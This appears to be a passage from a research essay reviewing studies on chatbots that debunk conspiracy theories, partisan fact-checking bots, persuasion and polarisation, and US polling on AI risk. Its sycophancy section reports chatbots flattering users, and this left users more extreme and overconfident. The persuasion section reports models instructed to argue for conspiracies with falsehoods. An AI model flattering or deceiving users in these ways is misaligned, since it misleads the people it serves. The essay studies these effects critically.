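Chatbots might counter a conspiracy theory more easily while it is new and few people are committed to it. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories as they emerge. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, researchers recruited 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

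### Whether the facts or the machine persuade people

A chatbot differs from a human opponent in that it is polite, seems neutral, never tires, and can produce evidence on almost anything. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
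|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| Model has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model turned to stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so apparent neutrality or a friendly manner could still contribute to the effect.

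A full conversation seems to work only somewhat better than a single tailored message. In a second experiment, with 903 believers, the conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points, the single message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4.

Costello and colleagues argue that these results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the motivated reasoning account. That seems right, but the results leave plenty of room for a milder bias. Belief in the second experiment fell on average from 80.5 to 65.9, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A believer who moved by the average amount therefore gave the whole conversation a likelihood ratio of about 2. Tappin and colleagues' participants should have given the same weight to the single word TRUE or FALSE from a signal that was right two times in three. A detailed rebuttal of a baseless theory surely deserves more. Responses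 also varied widely between people. In the first experiment, about 45 per cent of those who explained their reaction to the evidence hadn't lowered their rating at all.

The researchers also asked how many of each participant's friends and relatives agreed with the theory, the closest these experiments came to measuring group pressure. They found no clear sign that agreement among friends weakened the effect. Among the quarter or so who reported the most agreement, the conversation still left belief 7.3 points lower than an unrelated chat did. The average effect was about 13 points. The difference could be due to chance, but even if support from friends does weaken the effect, it doesn't seem to cancel it.

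Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but all of them were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and what participants were told made no significant difference.

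*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result with theories about Covid. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a student. The researchers excluded 87 people from the second group, roughly a third of it, because they doubted their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general, although gender was the only measured difference between them and the people excluded.

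Ballot and colleagues had expected the reverse, because losing an argument to a machine should be less embarrassing. Instead, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their dignity. People may especially distrust AI on health, or they may have grown warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. In either case, the effect doesn't require people to see the machine as neutral, and a person with the same facts at hand might do as well.

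The idea that privacy helps is still a conjecture. These experiments compared a chatbot with an anonymous stranger, who couldn't tell a participant's friends what the participant had said. In a proper test, researchers would tell half of the participants that their friends were going to read the conversation.

A chatbot can make checking easier and still leave people checking less. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. In the earlier rule for checking, a × d² > e, a fluent reply can lower d, the error a person expects. Suppose a reply leads someone to expect an error of 5 points instead of 20. With a = 1, she will check it only if the effort of checking is below 25, whereas before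 she would have checked if it was below 400.

### Fact-checkers with a political leaning

People who can choose a chatbot may choose one that matches their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two fact-checking bots built from the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was instructed to convey its side's principles.

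When 293 Americans could choose a chatbot, 88.8 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Political loyalty can't fully explain these choices, because 75.4 per cent of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot. Participants saw only a list of example outlets for each bot, so some may have chosen the bot whose outlets they knew best or thought most reliable.

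Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, questioned the bot about it, and rated their trust again. In an earlier experiment, 412 people used both bots in random order. The table shows how average trust changed.

| Headline and verdict | Assigned bots | Chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
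| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the bots whether or not they shared a bot's politics. A mismatch mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from a person's own views. People's trust in these headlines rose less when they thought the bot was also far from them politically than when they thought it was moderate. False headlines showed no such pattern. Rathje and colleagues found something similar with payments, which also made the most difference for true news from the other side. People seem to need an extra reason to accept unwelcome but true news, and hearing it from a source they don't see as an opponent may be one.

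Trusting a bot's verdicts is useful only if they are accurate. The left bot judged 88 to 91 per cent of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and the type of headline, and the right bot 80 to 91 per cent. Both were instructed to cite independent fact-checkers whenever they could, which probably explains why two bots with opposite leanings did so well. Even at the lowest of those figures, both bots would have been right about at least two-thirds of the headlines if they had judged the same ones. He and colleagues' participants were therefore choosing between bots that mostly gave the same answers in different styles. A commercial chatbot with a political slant doesn't have to consult fact-checkers at all. He and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment in which an older version of ChatGPT labelled only 15 per cent of true headlines as true.

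A chatbot can lose influence if people think it is politically biased, even if it isn't. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about that belief. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the other party, and the strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

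Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 per cent reversed their view without a warning and 22 per cent with one.

People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as directional reasoning. However, someone who wanted only the truth would also have good reason to discount a source they were told was slanted, and might question it more closely. The warning's effect didn't vary significantly with how much people disliked the other party, or with whether their own party favours the mistaken belief. Ordinary distrust explains that pattern at least as well as party loyalty does.

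### Chatbots that speak for a party

Other researchers have used chatbots to reduce hostility between parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. They randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. They measured hostility as how much more warmly participants felt towards their own party than the other. This difference averaged 47.5 points out of 100 at the start.

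Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 5.3 points, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Participants didn't change their positions on the issue, and they found the surprising conversations less satisfying. A month later, nearly all of the effects had gone.

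Participants also came to think that the other party's members were closer to their own view. The researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion at random, so it contained no information about what real Democrats or Republicans think. In this case, people became less hostile by drawing a favorable conclusion about the other party that their evidence didn't support.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had participants talk to a chatbot that was told to answer as a typical member of the other party. They compared participants' beliefs about that party with its members' real answers to six statements about buying green products. Before the chat, Democrats greatly underestimated how favourable Republicans were to buying such products. After ten minutes with the chatbot, participants' estimates were on average 0.39 points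 closer to the real answers on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

The chatbot did not represent Republicans accurately. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on the scale, while the Republican chatbot's answers came to 3.08. A Democrat who believed everything it told her would still have thought Republicans less green than they are, and her estimate improved only because her first guess was even further off.

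In a later experiment in the same series, people chose between talking to a real opponent and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Of those who had just talked to such a chatbot about immigration, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. But most of the added warmth disappeared within a week, much as opinions drifted back after America in One Room.

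Both teams mainly measured feelings and beliefs about other people, which can improve without anyone weighing political evidence more fairly. Less hostility might later make it easier to weigh evidence fairly, but neither team tested this.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that some researchers measure it by counting agreement with false claims, others by counting approval of what a user did in a quarrel, and still others by counting support for the user's political opinions. A model could do one of these often and another rarely.

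*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments on politics, which had 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they thought the challenging one was highly biased.

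Rathje, Ye and colleagues traced the change in people's views to the one-sided facts the agreeable chatbot supplied. Its praise mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. The five bypass opponents had the same problem when they became surer of themselves by pooling arguments that mostly favoured one side. A person with an agreeable chatbot can become surer in this way without first finding people who agree.

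Even someone who reasons well can become more confident in a wrong guess if a chatbot shows her only examples that fit it. Suppose she is trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers and guesses "even numbers going up", when the real rule is "any numbers going up". Examples such as 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 14 fit both rules, so they can't show her that she is wrong, yet each one makes her more confident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people did a rule-discovery task of this kind. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

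Flattery also affects personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted that model more. The flattering model approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the result may apply to ordinary products.

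Participants in research by Tetlock and colleagues shifted their opinions towards the known views of their audience. A flattering chatbot removes most of what makes accountability useful because it adapts to the user instead, so users get approval without having to change or defend their views.

### Persuasion and truth

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring messages to the individual added much less. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and if facts are what persuade people, it matters a great deal whether they are true.

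The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may be because a model that has to give many supporting facts runs out of accurate ones, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that promoted candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Removing factual claims made the chatbots much less persuasive. Chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones in all three countries.

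False claims can persuade people about as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and came away with more trust in AI.

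In the same experiments, however, arguments against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for it did, and a later correction could undo the harm. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused the task. People who heard the case for a conspiracy wrote much the same social media posts as before, while those who heard the case against it wrote considerably more accurate ones.

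When people change their minds in response to a chatbot's evidence, this shows that they respond to what looks like evidence. They may well have an accuracy goal, but it protects them only if they can tell good information from bad, and they usually can't check in a conversation lasting a few minutes. Much therefore depends on the instructions that a company or campaign gives the model.

### Feeds

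A social media feed affects reasoning more indirectly, by selecting what people see and whose approval they think about. Researchers have tested several ways of changing the feed.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, some users saw fewer of these posts and others saw more. Seeing fewer made users feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points cooler.

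Broader changes to feeds have had little effect. During the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. After three months, they found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. Nyhan and colleagues cut the content from like-minded sources in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users by about a third and found no measurable effect on hostility or belief in false claims.

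Showing people the other side can make things worse. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment that filled Twitter users' feeds with posts from the opposing political camp. The users became more engaged, but didn't say they understood that camp any better. In another experiment, recommending opposing accounts to follow made users less willing to talk to an opponent.

One explanation for the difference is that hostile posts make people angry, while the order of posts and the politics of their authors matter less. This fits Weeks's finding that anger ties people's beliefs more closely to their party. But the X experiment measured warmth and emotions, not whether people judged evidence more accurately. Its effect was also small compared with the 14 or 15 points by which participants warmed to the other party at America in One Room, a weekend event in Dallas, though a feed can reach millions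 of people every day.

### A shared referee or one for each side

Some of this evidence suggests that both sides could come to accept AI systems as a way to settle factual disputes. Fact-checking bots changed people's trust in headlines regardless of the politics of the person or the bot, and ChatGPT corrected mistaken economic beliefs among both Democrats and Republicans. He and colleagues cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who found growing demand from both parties for chatbots to check facts on X.

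Other evidence suggests that each side will have its own chatbot. In the same work, Renault and colleagues found that Republicans on X tended to ask Grok, which its makers have advertised as "not woke", rather than the more neutral Perplexity. People prefer chatbots that agree with them and don't recognise the bias. They also judge a chatbot partly by whether it confirms what they think. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had Americans use ChatGPT to assess climate claims, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found ChatGPT more credible. That needn't be motivated reasoning, since people can have an honest reason to distrust a source that contradicts what they already believe, as Ben did with the stranger.

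People's choice of chatbot or feed probably matters more than how they react while using it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's figures, a chatbot reduces a mistaken belief by 1.20 points among people who trust it and by 0.86 among people who have heard that it is biased against them. If, hypothetically, half of the people who had heard this stopped using the chatbot, the average reduction across that group, including those who quit, would fall to 0.43. The strongest warning did make participants less willing to talk about politics with an AI again.

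Most experiments can't measure this choice because they pay people to take part. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had to question the bot about each headline before they could continue. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, believers sat through a rebuttal that few of them would have looked for. At home, people decide whether to ask, word the question their own way and can close the window when they dislike the answer. Researchers can't fill the gap by simulating users with language models either, because Pate and colleagues found that none of the ten models they tested reliably reproduced the results of four human studies of political motivated reasoning.

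The few studies of willingness to engage have had mixed results. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people how long they would think about their own death to avoid talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes. People accepted an average of almost ten minutes to avoid a human opponent and five to avoid an AI one, so they disliked the AI conversation less but still disliked it.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people found contact by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a human campaigner, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted similarly to any contact that openly aimed to persuade them. A chatbot that people choose to consult may avoid both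 objections, but people will then also choose which chatbot to consult.

Each forecast could come true for different questions, since few factual beliefs become signs of loyalty. Democrats and Republicans might ask the same chatbot about antibiotics or mobile-phone radiation and accept its answers, but use different chatbots for questions about election fraud and gun control.

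## Whether AI risk has become a party question in the United States

In the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were, but most people in both parties wanted the government to regulate it more. How far apart the parties looked depended heavily on what pollsters asked.

### What pollsters asked in 2026

In late September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But similar shares of each party thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults held that view (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing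 too fast*).

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers another September poll, on how serious people thought the risks of AI were. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and on what AI's impact on the country would be over the next ten years. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives October results on whether people wanted more or less regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a mid-September online poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between safety and innovation as their priority for AI and judged President Trump's handling of it.

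The table shows the percentage of each party that gave each answer, from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| Safety is the priority, not innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74 | 61 | 13 |
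| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | 4 | 40 | 36 |

Some of the variation comes from the wording. YouGov's figure leaves out Republicans who thought the risks were serious but not very serious. A question about what the government has done is also partly a question about the Trump administration. A Democrat might answer "too little" because she wants strict rules, or because she thinks this president does most things badly. Few people in either party said the government had regulated AI too much (8 per cent of Democrats and 9 per cent of Republicans). The main difference was that 31 per cent of Republicans, but only 12 per cent of Democrats, thought the amount was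 about right.

In an earlier round of the Annenberg survey, from February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said there was "too little" regulation of AI, a gap of 24 points. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* was therefore wrong to claim that the partisan gap on regulation "shrinks to almost nothing" in that round. The gap is small only compared with the gaps on questions that name politicians. The parties were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have handled AI regulation better than he did, and this was the smallest gap on any policy for which the survey compared the two.

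Wording matters just as much in polls about human extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of people in a September Politico poll said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But when YouGov (2026) asked in late May whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, only 22 per cent agreed. The two results are compatible because people can think a disaster is possible without thinking it is certain.

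### Whether the gap is growing

The strongest evidence that Americans are dividing over AI risk concerns human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were worried about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

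The evidence on the pace of AI is harder to interpret. In YouGov's poll from late May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points. The two organisations used different panels and different questions, so the larger gap does not establish that the parties moved apart over the summer. One organisation would need to ask the same question twice to show a change.

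The Annenberg researchers asked the same questions in late winter and in summer, and 1,241 people answered both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The parties moved in the same direction by similar amounts, much as people on opposite sides tend to do in persuasion experiments.

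AI companies' reputations have become more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). However, the poll measures opinions of companies, and someone can admire OpenAI and still consider its technology dangerous.

In June 2026, 52 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, the same share as in summer 2023. This general unease doesn't seem to follow party lines. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

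### Which party people trust

If AI were already a party question, we would expect voters to know which party they trusted on it, but polls disagree about which party is ahead. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. In April, Fox News (2026) had found the Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 per cent, within the margin of error.

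The answers a poll offers make a large difference to its results. Fox's two figures add up to 97 per cent, so nearly everyone picked a party. In the AP-NORC poll, where people could say they trusted neither party, 39 per cent did, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

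Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. Shortly before the November midterms, Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) described a survey that found distrust of large technology companies in both parties.

### How an issue acquires sides

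Several American states passed AI laws with votes from both parties before most people had heard of chatbots. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, uses four cases from 2019 to 2022 and a survey of 129 state legislators to study what makes a new issue partisan. It identifies four triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue becomes attached to.

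In 2019 Idaho passed a law on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The debate over it illustrates why it matters how a problem is defined. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One legislator denied that it was, and a representative of defence lawyers said the existing bail system was more unfair. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised instead that nobody could see how the software weighed the facts about a defendant. The legislature removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for openness, and passed the bill unanimously.

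In Illinois, the choice of policy tool seems to have affected Republican support. A 2019 law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews, and both parties supported it. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The survey also found a party difference over policy tools, with 67 per cent of Democratic legislators preferring formal regulation of AI to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

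Two Colorado bills show how witnesses can affect a legislature's vote. In 2021, insurance associations testified against a bill on insurers' use of AI, and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, while law enforcement representatives were divided. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

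Businesses sometimes push Republicans toward regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened its members' income. Jacobson and colleagues expect such alliances to become rarer as AI developers get better at lobbying.

The facial recognition bill applied to schools as well as the police, which may have stopped it from becoming another argument about crime. That could help because the parties seem to disagree more about police use of AI than about some other uses. In the survey of legislators, 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 and 31 per cent for driverless cars. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a less divisive policy area "subsystem shopping".

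The four cases can't show how much each trigger matters, because several changed at once. The Illinois amendment introduced both the subject of race and a new duty to report. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem, the witnesses and the policy area. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could have missed triggers strong enough to stop a bill from passing. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted answered the survey.

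The 2026 polls fit the idea that AI becomes partisan when it involves an issue the parties already dispute. The Annenberg researchers asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, some in winter and some in summer. The parties differed most on the environment, where 58 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans expected harm. On medical research, 57 per cent of each party expected benefits. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties also differed on whether minimising environmental harm and competing with other countries should be government priorities.

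Competition with China matters most for AI risk because it changes what people think they are deciding. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has opposed slowing AI development for fear that China will gain an advantage. In the Politico poll that Goddard describes, Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping a lead over other countries. Such a voter may worry as much as a Democrat that AI will escape human control, but think an American slowdown would only let China build it first. The two would then disagree about policy and about what China would do, but not about how dangerous AI is.

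### A politician with no party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to see what happens when politicians take up the subject. They randomly assigned participants to read either no statement or one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

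Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
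|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The statements changed people's policy views in the expected directions, but none clearly made people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues suggest this is why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI.

They also conclude that the statements reduced polarisation, by which they mean that people moved away from the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. This does not measure the distance between Democrats and Republicans. Among those willing to sign a petition, the optimistic statement raised the share who chose the balanced one by 3.9 percentage points, and the balanced statement raised it by 6.1. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect.

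Participants in the experiment showed little sign of defending what they already thought. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. But when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views.

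The fictitious politician had no party, and about 84 per cent of participants didn't think the survey had a political purpose. Voters usually know a real politician's party, so they may accept or reject a speech before considering its argument. The statements were also about the economy rather than the loss of human control. The researchers finished their main survey on 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election, so participants hadn't yet seen how Trump's second administration would approach AI.

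Even without party labels, hearing different arguments could produce a gap between the parties. Among the American participants, the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points and the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.3. If Republicans heard only the optimistic statement and Democrats only the pessimistic one, they would end up 12 points further apart. That is close to the 13-point gap Navigator Research found on regulation. However, the questions differ, and people would have to keep hearing the statements for the effect to last.

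YouGov's poll from late May asked people whether they agreed with statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV, the heads of AI companies and their critics, without naming the speakers. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates. If YouGov had named him to half of the participants, it could have measured how much people's feelings about a speaker affect their responses.

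*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, tests whether it matters which group people have in mind. Participants reflect on an economic group they belong to, on a cultural group, or on neither, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems. If the two kinds of reflection lead people to give differently, the way AI divides the public may depend on whether politicians present it as a matter of income or of culture. The trial was due to run until 1 November 2026. Even with the planned maximum of 800 participants, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about half a standard deviation, in how members of opposing groups respond.

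### Values, trust and leaders

A gap between the parties doesn't prove that anyone is reasoning from loyalty, since people who want only the truth can disagree. Differences in values, trust in the government, or what party leaders say could each have produced the gap over AI.

Someone who thinks that regulation usually does more harm than good has a reason to want fewer rules for AI, however dangerous she thinks it is. The Republican legislators who preferred looser oversight may have thought this way. British evidence also suggests that values matter. NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see the benefits of various AI applications more favourably, and they had little reason to take their opinions from American politicians. But values usually change slowly, so they don't easily explain why American liberals were slightly less worried than conservatives about extinction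 in 2023 and 17 points more worried in 2026, unless people needed those years to work out what their values implied about a new technology.

Trust in the government can change as soon as a new president takes office. The Washington Times cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. CBS News found that most Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, while Republicans were divided.

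This distrust can affect even an honest estimate of how dangerous AI is. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican have the same opinion of the technology and the companies, and both see a 40 per cent chance that companies will cause a disaster if nobody stops them. The Democrat thinks the government would prevent it one time in four, so she puts the risk at 30 per cent. The Republican thinks it would do so three times in four, so he puts the risk at 10 per cent.

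A change in trust could also account for the trend in worry about extinction. News about AI might have raised worry by 9 points among everyone between 2023 and 2026, while the change from President Biden to President Trump added 10 points among liberals and subtracted 10 among conservatives. Liberals would then have gone from 42 to 61 per cent and conservatives from 45 to 44, as YouGov found. Many other combinations would fit the same figures, but this one shows that conservatives' worry could have stayed steady because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out.

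Leaders' cues could have produced the same pattern. When Trump plays down the need for caution, he gives his supporters a reason to worry less and his opponents a reason to worry more. But Republicans seem to follow him only partly. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of them approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 per cent weren't sure. More of them thought he put innovation first (42 per cent) than safety (28 per cent), yet 73 per cent put safety first themselves. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that in May only 13 per cent of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

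A cue from Trump may also have affected companies' reputations. Earlier in 2026, he and his defence secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the Axios Harris Poll, Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties, while OpenAI's was much better among Republicans. The dispute may have reduced Republican support for Anthropic, but the poll hadn't included the company before, so there is no earlier score for comparison. Republicans who thought less of Anthropic may also have had their own reasons to disagree with its decision.

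The three explanations lead to different predictions about the gap. If trust in the government causes it, it should shrink or reverse when a Democrat becomes president. If values cause it, it should outlast any one administration. If leaders' cues cause it, it should narrow when prominent Republicans call for stricter control of AI, even if Trump is still in office.

An experiment could test the effect of leaders sooner. Researchers would show everyone the same warning about AI and attribute it to Trump, to a leading Democrat or to nobody. As in Little and Nunnari's first experiment, they would tell some people who the speaker was before the warning and others after it, to check whether knowing the speaker biased how people read it.

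## Public deliberation about AI risk

The public would find it hard to argue well about AI risk even if neither American party ever took a side on it. It may take decades to learn whether the gravest warnings were right. One citizen's opinion changes almost nothing, the evidence is technical, and the warnings are about deaths on an enormous scale.

Slow feedback should weaken accuracy goals, because someone making a forecast about AI for 2100 has little fear of looking foolish. Experiments that paid people for correct answers support this only indirectly. Payment narrowed the gap between partisans' answers, so loyalty presumably has more influence when accuracy earns nothing, but the experiments didn't compare early feedback with late feedback.

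Kahan's theory predicts that people will adopt whatever answer suits their group, because one person's opinion changes so little, but this applies only when the group has an answer. A woman whose friends never talk about AI gains nothing by forming an opinion out of loyalty to them, so if she gets the facts wrong, inattention is the more likely reason.

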